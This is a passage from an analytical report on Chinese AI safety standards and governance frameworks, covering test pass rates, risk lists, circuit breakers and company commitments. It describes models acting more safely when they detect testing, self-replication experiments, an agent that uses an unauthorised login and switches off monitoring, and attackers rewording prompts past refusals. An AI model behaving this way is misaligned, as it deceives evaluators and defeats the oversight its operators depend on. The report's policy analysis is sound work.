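Ignorance among the drafters is the least likely explanation. Fudan University helped draft both TC260-003 and the final standard. One of the main drafters of TC260-003 is a Yang Min, whose name has the same characters as that of Fudan's dean of computer science. The dean later led a study of models that behave more safely when they detect that they are being tested. AI Safety in China summarised the study in the same issue as the final standards.

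### Changes for powerful models

Other revisions also affect the assessment's scope. The October 2023 draft barred providers from research and development on a foundation model not filed with the authorities. TC260-003 limited this restriction to services built on someone else's foundation model. The national standard, which developers now use to assess themselves, has no such clause, though the authorities may still insist on a filed model.

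TC260's October draft required a new assessment and a new filing after an important update. The texts from February onwards require only the assessment, which the company organises itself. None of them defines an important update. A company that replaces its model with one far better at finding software flaws has to rerun its content tests, but no clause requires it to check whether the new ability is dangerous.

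TC260-003 also required an assessment of the supply chain for chips, software and computing power, to check whether supplies would continue. It therefore treated computing power much as the Interim Measures do, as a resource that might run short. The final standard dropped this requirement.

Requirements added in 2025 cover models that run on a user's own device. Providers must activate the service through official channels, include a module that checks output against a keyword library, keep logs, and send security updates when the device is online. These requirements go further than the Interim Measures in covering models that run outside a company's servers. AI Safety in China says they may matter for some open-source models that organisations run on their own premises, but doubts that anyone can enforce them. The doubt seems justified, because although a phone maker can install the keyword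 module, someone who downloads open weights to get help with a weapon will leave it out.

### The risk list and the training data

Everything a company tests depends on a list of 31 risks in Appendix A, which hardly changed between October 2023 and April 2025. The list has five classes:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", from subversion to obscenity;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
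- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, from privacy to physical and mental health;
- two failures in sensitive services such as medicine, namely answers that are badly wrong and answers that are no help.

The first class repeats the prohibitions in Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost word for word, so it treats weapons as Article 4 does. An assessor could classify a recipe for a toxin under one of the broader items, but no item requires a question about toxins.

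The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect from it. The company checks the data again after collection, then filters all of it with keywords, classification models (software that sorts text or images into categories) and human spot checks.

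People then examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the data. At least 96% must be free of the listed risks, so up to 160 of 4,000 may fail. Software also examines at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. In a collection of a billion items, the software would check at least 100 million, and the company would still pass this check if two million of them were found to be bad. The final standard applies both checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

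These tolerances are reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, because nobody can clean a large part of the internet perfectly, and one more insult among billions of sentences won't change a model much. The same reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous technical knowledge, since a few good laboratory protocols might be enough to teach a model something useful. Neither the data tests nor Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires checking for such protocols.

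Two companion standards, issued on the same day, add detail for the same 31 risks, one on training and fine-tuning data and the other on annotation. According to AI Safety in China, the annotation standard requires at least 200 pieces of fine-tuning data for each risk, but the minimum share of safety annotations was cut from 30% in the draft to 3% in the final version.

### Keywords, questions and refusals

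Next the company builds its test materials, which must include a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly. The library needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight political and moral risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums account for only 2,500 entries, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 7,500. It may include the names of pathogens but is not required to.

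The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two classes and at least 20 for each of the others. The company updates it monthly. In the final version of the standard, the bank must also cover every language and type of content that the service offers.

Two smaller question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two classes. The other contains at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and on gender, age, occupation and health. The second bank prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

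The figures in this table are the same in all four texts, except that the final standard sets the training-data samples for each type of content.

| Test | Smallest pool | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | All the data | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | All the data | 10% | 98% clean | 2% of the sample |
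| Generated answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | 90% clean | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The pass rate for answers applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter on a badly behaved model. It has to train the model itself to behave well. This helps if the weights later leave the company, because the model still refuses until someone removes the refusals.

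The State Administration for Market Regulation's final text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, and to answer all others. The supposed vaccine researcher whose bacteria keep dying asks a question that sounds like a student's, so on a literal reading the model should help him. Officials would probably not punish a company for refusing, and the test tolerates a few unnecessary refusals. Still, the rule identifies dangerous requests by how they sound, and a careful person who wants help with a weapon will try to sound harmless.

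### What a 90% pass rate can show

The main test sets a minimum pass rate. If a company draws 1,000 questions and 90% of the answers must pass, up to 100 may fail. The standard counts all failures equally, so a rude remark about someone's home province counts the same as a usable plan for spreading a pathogen.

A company might build the smallest permitted question bank, with 2,000 questions, and devote 20 of them to biological weapons. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about ten of those 20. If the model answered all ten in full and made no other mistake, it would score 99%.

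A risk in the first two classes may have as few as 50 questions, or 2.5% of the bank. A model that failed every question on four such risks but made no other mistakes would score exactly 90% overall and pass.

The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If only 20 of the 500 questions concern a particular risk and the model answers all of them instead of refusing, a draw of 300 would include about 12. The limit is 15, so the model would usually pass. If the company divided its questions evenly among the 17 risks, each would have about 29, a draw would include nearly 18 of those, and the model would usually fail. Whether the test detects a total failure on one risk therefore depends on how many questions the company includes about it.

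For most of the 31 risks, a pass rate is still a sensible measure. A biased or insulting answer does limited damage, users can complain about it, and the company can correct the model. Halving the failure rate also roughly halves the total harm. Judges will disagree about what "harms the national image", and requiring a perfect score would push companies towards models that refuse nearly everything. The drafters evidently considered this trade-off when they capped unnecessary refusals at 5%.

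None of this holds for help with a mass-casualty weapon, where one complete answer to someone able to use it may be enough and nobody can correct the model afterwards. A good score is also weak evidence that such answers are rare. If a model gave dangerous help once in 10,000 relevant requests, a test of 1,000 relevant questions would find no failures about nine times in ten. Even a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000.

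A random draw also does not imitate an attacker, who rewords a question until one version works. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than that.

The 90% requirement is arguably only a minimum for raw output, and providers must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material. These safeguards reduce the number of bad answers, but keyword lists and classifiers built around the 31 risks have little to detect in a question that looks innocent.

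The score also doesn't measure capability, so two models with identical scores may differ greatly in how dangerous their failures are. Someone testing for catastrophic risk would test the model with its refusals removed, and would treat certain failures as decisive even if they occurred only once. The Fudan study found that more capable models were more likely to alter their behaviour under evaluation, so a bank of obvious test questions may overstate the safety of the most capable models.

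### What "recommended" means in a filing

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so companies are not legally required to follow it. But the introduction to the final text describes it as support for filing and registration, and as mainly for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise society, which are the services Article 17 covers.

Under TC260-003, for example, a company's filing includes an assessment report with the result for each provision and supporting material. If the company does the assessment itself, at least three responsible people sign the report, including its legal representative. The company may use a different method from the one in the document if it shows that the method is equally effective. It may also report that it hasn't yet met a requirement, if it explains what it has done and how it plans to comply. The document sets no automatic penalty for a low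 score, and the authorities decide what follows.

According to AI Safety in China, the 2025 standards are de facto requirements because companies must submit their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they register. A company that departed from the "recommended" standards would probably have to justify this to the officials deciding on its registration. By 1 November 2025, the day the standard took effect, companies had filed 611 generative AI services and registered another 306 applications built on filed models, according to a CAC notice reported in GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025).

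This also explains why the sentence on long-term risks had little force. It was formally a "shall", but no company had to include it in a report. Officials could at least check the size of the keyword library by counting, although that was only a "should". Deleting the sentence therefore removed no test or threshold, but officials lost a line they could have cited when asking a company about self-replication or toxins. They now have to rely on the broader wording of the Interim Measures.

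Pressure to file doesn't guarantee careful testing either. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the final standard are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Companies write the questions, draw the samples and may grade the answers themselves. An official can examine the question bank, but would find it much harder to tell from a report whether a company tuned its model to those questions.

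Ng argues that regulators could ask developers to include biological weapons in the assessments they already submit. This would be administratively easy, because the authorities could add a 32nd risk and require 50 questions on it, and hundreds of companies would know how to comply.

But if officials kept the existing pass marks, a model could fail all 50 questions and lose only 2.5 points out of 100. A useful test would need its own pass mark, questions written and graded by specialists, and a way to keep the questions from leaking. It would also need to cover models that companies use only internally, which never go through a filing.

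## The AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 TC260 dropped a sentence about self-replication and weapons from the draft standard for generative AI services. It covered the same dangers in more detail in Framework 1.0, which it published on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. The framework lists risks and recommends responses, but companies aren't assessed against it. TC260 published Framework 2.0 during the next year's cybersecurity week, on 15 September 2025, and a third version followed in September 2026.

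Zhang notes in *China*, a legal overview of Framework 1.0, that the document is not a law, regulation or national standard. The official announcement of Framework 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, classes it as a TC260 technical document. TC260-003, with its question banks and pass marks, had the same formal rank. But it mattered more in practice because companies had to include the results of its tests in their filings, while they file nothing under the frameworks.

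### Where the first framework came from

The opening of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) presents the document as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals on international AI policy that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. TC260 names no other origin for the framework. The initiative stressed preventing risks and making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, according to a 2024 report on AI risk governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Control over AI was therefore already an official theme before the framework, though only in general terms.

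Two other events may have contributed, but TC260 mentions neither. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the British summit acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The declaration doesn't require signatories to pass domestic rules. That winter, TC260 added to the technical document its sentence on AI that deceives people or replicates itself. The timing is consistent with influence from Bletchley, but it is weak evidence.

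In July 2024 the Third Plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a decision that called for a system to supervise AI safety. The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the decision in an interview on 12 August, four weeks before TC260 published the framework. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, but his examples of misuse were leaked personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. The plenum gave the CAC a good reason to publish something on AI safety, but the framework's passages on biological weapons and machines that seize power more likely came from the experts TC260 consulted than from the plenum.

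### Twenty-six risks in two groups

Framework 1.0 lists 13 inherent AI risks, which come from the technology itself, and 13 application risks, which come from its use or misuse.

The inherent risks concern models, data and the systems that run them. They include unexplainable decisions, biased or poisoned training data, stolen model parameters and backdoors. They also include the risk that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips and software. This fits the Chinese word *ānquán*, which is broader than the English "safety" and also means "security".

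TC260 sorts the application risks into four kinds: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. Three of these 13 entries matter most for catastrophic risk.

The real-world group includes the misuse of "dual-use" items and technologies (those with both civilian and military uses). TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce what a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. This warning is much more precise than the Interim Measures' ban on endangering national security, because it specifies who might misuse AI (a non-expert) and how AI would help them. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets.

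A separate entry in the cyberspace group covers more ordinary cyberattacks, including password cracking, malicious code and phishing emails. According to the entry, AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

Loss of control is the last entry in the ethical group, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. TC260 describes a risk that future AI will acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Listing this as an ethical risk matters in practice because the technical countermeasures are organized by the same groups.

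### What the first framework proposed to do

TC260 recommends strictly selecting training data to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is its most specific proposal on any catastrophic risk. It also addresses the risk more directly than a content filter, because a model can't output information it never learned, even for someone who has downloaded its weights and removed its refusals.

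Deciding what to exclude is difficult. A developer can leave out a manual on nerve agents without losing much. But the chatbot user whose bacterial cultures keep dying needs ordinary microbiology, which also helps people make vaccines, so the model can still help him if the developer excludes only obvious weapons material. Excluding everything that might be useful to him would make the model much less useful to doctors and biologists.

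Nobody had to check whether companies followed the framework's advice to exclude weapons knowledge from their data. The 2025 national standard on generative AI services has no category for such knowledge, so a company could pass the standard's data checks without excluding it.

TC260 also recommends limiting a service to its intended uses, removing features that people might abuse, and tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent people from making weapons of mass destruction with them. A provider that knows its business customers could trace end use reasonably well. This is much harder for a public chatbot with millions of users, and close to impossible for an open-weight model.

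The countermeasures for AI that escapes control are much less developed. Under the heading for ethical risks, TC260 gives only two technical measures. One is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which doesn't address an AI system seeking power. The other is to equip AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and similar sectors with efficient emergency controls. These could help if a system in a power station went out of control, but they wouldn't cover a model in a developer's own laboratory, where a new and unusually capable system would probably run first.

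The two measures listed under cyberattacks protect the AI system or its users by guarding the model against tampering and keeping it from mishandling data. They don't stop someone from using the model to attack others, though the general advice to remove features open to abuse might.

AI Safety in China concluded that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks. That is a fair description of all the measures except the training-data proposal. The newsletter also pointed to broader recommendations that could help, such as sharing information about incidents and researching how to explain AI decisions.

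### A threshold without a number

The governance chapter contains a proposal that could have gone further than any of the technical measures. TC260 says that "we" should register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, along with systems used in specific industries. It also says these systems should have safety protection throughout their life cycle, including design, research, development and testing.

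This is a rough capability threshold, with computing power as one sign that a system needs closer supervision. Because the proposed protection starts at the design stage, it would cover an unreleased model that turns software flaws into working attacks. The Interim Measures exempt such a model.

But TC260 gave no figure for computing power and no test of reasoning, so a company reading the passage in 2024 could not have known whether its model was above the threshold. TC260 also didn't say which ministry would keep the register or what would happen to a developer that did not register.

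The framework ends with separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and general users. The ten guidelines for developers include securing the training environment, regularly running safety evaluations and being able to return to an earlier version of a product. Developers choose the aims and scope of the evaluations themselves, and none of the ten mentions weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication. Service providers should promptly report safety incidents to the authorities. The clearest instruction about human control is for users in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. They should make sure that AI operates under human authorisation and that they can switch quickly to other methods after an accident.

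So a hospital that buys an AI system gets clearer advice on keeping it under control than the company that built it.

### Why TC260 revised it after a year

The preface to Framework 2.0 attributes the revision to advances that were "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article that quotes the text at length, identifies two: reasoning models that greatly increased what AI could do, and small, efficient open-source models that made AI systems much easier to run. CNCERT-CC organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance.

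The revised document adds a third group of risks, which TC260 calls derivative. These are wider effects of AI on society and the environment, including falling demand for labour, heavy use of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. The group does not appear in the 2024 text, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, also describes it as new. Geopolitechs wrongly attributes it to the first version as well.

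The new group makes the framework more complete, but most of it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and it makes priorities harder to see. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in the second version and call their order of importance a key open question. A ministry could cite the framework to justify focusing on chatbot addiction, power consumption or biological weapons.

### Weapons knowledge in the second version

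Framework 2.0 refers to a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Jiang quotes TC260 as explaining that developers often train models on a broad range of data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also have tools that retrieve documents for the model to use in its answers. Extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn how to design, make and use weapons, and so undermine existing controls.

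Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. The point about retrieval is also new compared with Framework 1.0. Retrieval weakens the older countermeasure of filtering training data, because even if a developer removes every dangerous paper, a model with a search tool can find one online and explain it to the user.

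Yet the countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote from the second version is still to exclude sensitive data from training, in nearly the same words as in 2024, which does not address retrieval. Restricting what the search tool can return, or testing the whole system with the tool switched on, would address it better.

"Loss of control" here refers to governments losing control of dangerous knowledge, which differs from its usual meaning in discussions of AI. The AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. Framework 1.0 had already used the phrase for self-driving cars and medical systems that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a system no longer following rules or human wishes and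 people losing the ability to operate and manage it. A count of how often Chinese documents mention "loss of control" would therefore combine references to terrorism, self-driving car failures and machines that resist their operators.

### A sudden leap in intelligence

In the second version's discussion of AI escaping human control, TC260 says it can't rule out sudden and unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness, seek power and compete with humanity for control. Framework 1.0 already included all of this except the leaps.

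The leap matters mainly because it might come without warning. If a model's abilities grew gradually, regulators could wait for early signs, such as clumsy attempts at self-replication, before writing rules. Safeguards against a sudden leap would have to be in place beforehand. A framework that takes this possibility seriously should therefore ask developers to test models during training and to agree in advance on when they would stop.

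TC260's scenario combines observable behaviour with self-awareness, which makes the whole risk look more remote than some parts of it are. An engineer can check whether a system has copied itself to another server or obtained a password, but there is no accepted test for whether it is self-aware. A system also does not need self-awareness to behave in these ways. The agent in the third test case logs in to a supplier's server and switches off its monitoring because these steps help it finish a task.

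### A principle and a switch

Framework 1.0 had four governance principles: inclusive and prudent regulation, quick responses to new risks, a combination of technology and management, and international cooperation. Framework 2.0 adds a fifth, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. This is meant to avoid uncontrollable risks to human survival and development, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily.

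A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, saying that people should establish a system of control at critical stages and keep the final authority to decide. Sheehan and Singer also report a technical countermeasure for "extreme situations": circuit breakers, which stop an AI system when something goes wrong, and "one-click control".

The 2025 framework improves on the 2024 version, which had no technical measure specifically for loss of control. If an agent used a login it had not been given for its task to reach a supplier's server, a circuit breaker might immediately cut off its network access. The firm using the agent would lose an hour of repair work but would not have to explain the agent's actions to the supplier.

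However, the agent must not be able to disable the circuit breaker. In the test case, the agent disables the monitoring program when it gets in the way, and it might do the same to a circuit breaker running on the same machine. A circuit breaker on one company's servers also can't stop a copy of the agent that has reached someone else's servers. To know whether the circuit breaker works, a developer would have to test it on a capable agent with a reason to avoid it, and someone would have to decide what result was good enough.

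TC260 addressed emergencies again a week later, on 22 September 2025, when it released practice guidelines on responding to AI incidents, which AI Safety in China describes in detail. The guidelines cover harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks on AI systems, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. The highest level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams and drills, suspend services when necessary and report significant incidents to regulators.

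The guidelines briefly mention AI that shares hacking techniques, but not biological weapons or an AI system that its operators can't stop. The teams and reporting channels might still be useful in an emergency involving either. The framework published a week earlier had called for circuit breakers in extreme situations, but the guidelines don't explain how to build or use them, although guidelines on AI emergencies were the natural place to do so.

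### Open models as a benefit and a risk

In 2024 TC260 treated open-source AI mainly as a benefit. Framework 1.0 recommended open-sourcing AI technologies and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software to strengthen supply-chain security. This made sense for a country that feared losing access to foreign technology. The framework's risk list included the possibility that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it, but not criminal misuse of downloadable weights.

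According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 now warns in Framework 2.0 that open-source models make it easier for criminals to build malicious ones, and that defects in one model may spread as others adapt it. They call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, and attribute it to the rapid spread of such models from Chinese developers, which the government has generally supported.

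They find the proposed response unsatisfying, with good reason. TC260 recommends strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. This addresses accidental defects, but a criminal can train a malicious model from one that has no flaws. The recommendation doesn't ask developers to check for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights, or to withhold weights that fail a test.

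There is some evidence of misuse, though the best-known cases are modest. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a commentary on a separate report by CAICT staff and other officials, mentions KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and could be installed in under five minutes. The commentary also cites an analysis that found KawaiiGPT technically underwhelming, though it helped low-level hackers. So far, this evidence supports TC260's claim that open models make crime easier, but not a claim that they let beginners mount catastrophic attacks.

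Chinese legal scholars and industry specialists explained in a *Science* article, which AI Safety in China summarised, that Chinese regulation exempts both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They raised the possibility of "extreme risks" from misuse and suggested a more cautious approach to frontier models. The group included staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish model weights. The group's approach would distinguish a small open model that summarises emails from one that can help with a pathogen, which TC260's recommendation on flaws does not do.

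### How the grading works

Framework 1.0 called for grading AI systems but offered no method. Framework 2.0 grades risks by the application, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of use. SESEC lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A system's assessment depends heavily on how the assessor combines the factors, as two examples show. One is the unreleased model that finds flaws in software and builds attacks from them, and the other is a chatbot that tells bedtime stories to ten million children. In a method invented here for illustration, an assessor could score each factor from one to five and take the average.

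| System | Intelligence | Application | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model, used by a few engineers to write code | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Bedtime-story chatbot | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 |

The unreleased model and the chatbot would both score three after rounding, or "considerable". If the assessor instead gave the top grade to any system with a five for intelligence, the same facts would put the unreleased model two levels higher, at "extremely serious", and leave the chatbot at "considerable".

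Two of the three factors concern how people use a system, so a very capable model with few users could easily get a low grade. This makes sense for problems such as misinformation, where the harm grows with the audience, but less sense for a model that one thief could steal and use against thousands of companies.

The framework's grades carry no legal duties, so even "extremely serious" does not require anyone to notify a ministry, delay a release or secure the model's weights. TC260 wants regulators in fields such as health or finance to adapt the grading system to their own sectors. Health authorities might, for example, require outside testing for a diagnostic system graded "major", and a hospital would then have a duty under that rule.

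Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 began work on a more exact method by inviting organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Article 16 of the Interim Measures requires ministries to write rules or guidelines on classification and grading, and they could draw on the finished standard. But the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, and the planned standard, judging by its title, grades applications. A developer could argue that a model still in the laboratory has no application to grade.

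### The two versions side by side

The table compares the two versions on the risks where the wording or the remedy changed most.

| Risk | Version | Wording of the risk | Countermeasure | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | 1.0 | Non-experts need less ability to make or obtain weapons | Exclude sensitive training data; trace end use | Developers, providers and users |
| Weapons knowledge | 2.0 | Training data and retrieval may help terrorists acquire weapons know-how | Exclude sensitive training data | Developers, providers and users, by stage |
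| AI escaping control | 1.0 | AI may replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control | Emergency controls in key sectors | Mainly users in key sectors |
| AI escaping control | 2.0 | The same, possibly after a sudden leap in intelligence | Circuit breakers; final decisions by humans | Developers, providers and users, by stage |
| Open models | 1.0 | Flaws pass to models built on a foundation model | Track and repair flaws in the supply chain | Developers, providers and users |
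| Open models | 2.0 | Flaws spread; criminals can train malicious models more easily | Assess how flaws spread | Developers, providers and users, by stage |

The "by stage" entries reflect a change in the guidelines. The first version had separate lists for developers, providers and users. The second arranges more than 30 measures by stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps, and it suits a model that a company keeps changing after release. But one stage can involve several companies. If one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, they still have to settle who follows an instruction to check for vulnerabilities during deployment.

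Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The comparison fits the second version's guidance on practical matters, such as keeping logs and being able to restore an earlier version, but not its treatment of catastrophic risk, which doesn't specify which tests to run, what results are too dangerous or how to respond to them.

### A preview of binding standards?

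Sheehan and Singer read Framework 2.0 mainly as a guide for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. China presented it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before launching a different AI initiative at the United Nations. The first version had also led to domestic standards, which is stronger evidence for this reading than the choice of venue. Sheehan and Singer also consider whether the framework is chiefly diplomacy, since TC260 released official English translations of both versions and linked them to Xi's international initiative.

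AI Safety in China (2025) reports that the technical standards plans of early 2025 included frontier risks. Some of the planned standards had taken effect by October 2025.

This record supports Sheehan and Singer's general point, but the finished standards they mention are about labelling AI-generated content. Labelling fits easily into the CAC's existing work, and an inspector can see whether a label is there. The 2025 standard on generative AI services left out long-term risks, and the guidelines on emergencies barely mentioned frontier risks. By late 2025 there was good evidence that a framework could lead to binding rules on content, but much less evidence that it would lead to binding rules on self-replication or weapons.

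Testing is one reason for the difference, because a regulator can require a test only if somebody knows how to carry it out. TC260 called for a system of AI safety assessment in Framework 2.0, but Sheehan and Singer judge that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

### Human survival or a medium-to-low priority

Chinese experts also disagreed, at least in emphasis, about how urgent loss of control was. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's official website that the new focus on keeping AI under human control was a "major leap" and that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, welcomed the attention to existential risks, including weapons of mass destruction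 and uncontrollable AI behaviour, as one of the most important updates.

The CAC presumably found Wang's commentary acceptable, since it published it, but that doesn't make the commentary a statement of how the CAC will regulate. Sheehan and Singer, discussing Hong's commentary, warn that such explainers are an imperfect guide to future rules.

On 24 November 2025, ten weeks after Framework 2.0, CAICT published a report that set explicit priorities among AI risks. AI Safety in China explains that CAICT ranked the risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave a medium-to-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got a medium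 priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, even though each leak does less damage.

CAICT ranked risks by which ones deserved regulators' attention first, not by expected harm. That is reasonable, since regulators have limited staff and can do more about a current data leak than about a system that does not exist. A ranking by expected harm could still put loss of control above data leaks. If loss of control were a thousand times less likely but did a million times as much damage, its expected harm would be a thousand times greater.

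The argument is weak if preparation takes years or if abilities arrive in the sudden leap that TC260 describes. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The estimate of low maturity is also open to challenge. In Shanghai AI Laboratory tests summarised by AI Safety in China, over half of 21 language models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers built scenarios in which a model might benefit from copying itself, so the result doesn't show that models would escape in ordinary use. But it does suggest that researchers could already test for one part of the feared behaviour without waiting for self-aware machines.

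The treatment of weapons risks is harder to explain. AI Safety in China describes the lack of discussion of CBRN risks in the CAICT report as surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues didn't mention AI-driven risks. The newsletter suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had recently co-hosted.

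Wang, Hong and CAICT don't strictly contradict one another, since a person can believe both that AI might threaten human survival and that a regulator should fix data leaks first. They also worked for different institutions. CAICT answers to the industry ministry and TC260 to the CAC. But a developer that read both the framework and the CAICT report would have had little reason to expect a binding rule on loss of control soon.

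China's political leadership had apparently not settled its position on AI safety. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment. But according to AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. Six months later, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cited Framework 2.0 as evidence that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but thought the government was still undecided about it.

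## Company commitments and tests of Chinese models

By late 2024 TC260 had described weapons misuse and loss of control at length, but no binding Chinese rule required developers to test their models for either. Some developers said they took the risks seriously anyway. Zhang Peng, who runs the start-up Zhipu (now Z.ai), told the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed advance preparation (ZDNet Korea, *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, 2025).

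### The commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as younger model developers such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. The AI Industry Alliance launched the commitments. This trade body works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

According to AI Safety in China, the signatories promised to fund dedicated safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open with outsiders, and research the safety of frontier systems, especially AI agents and robots. They also promised rigorous testing, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour.

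Much of this resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical language in the two texts and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese companies went further on one point by specifically promising to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects.

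The Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines. A company that signs them agrees to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese commitments put much less weight on such thresholds. A company could keep its promise to test a model for help with weapons, find that the model helps a great deal, and still release it. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

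CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. It also pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get, but CAICT wanted the answers to compile good practice. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking the answers, and companies that didn't report faced no penalty.

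The signatories could still reasonably suspect that the commitments would become rules. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a pledge that later formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, companies renewed the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was not among them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which gives no reason. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions that the alliance also led a separate set of commitments on AI agent safety that 13 Chinese companies signed.

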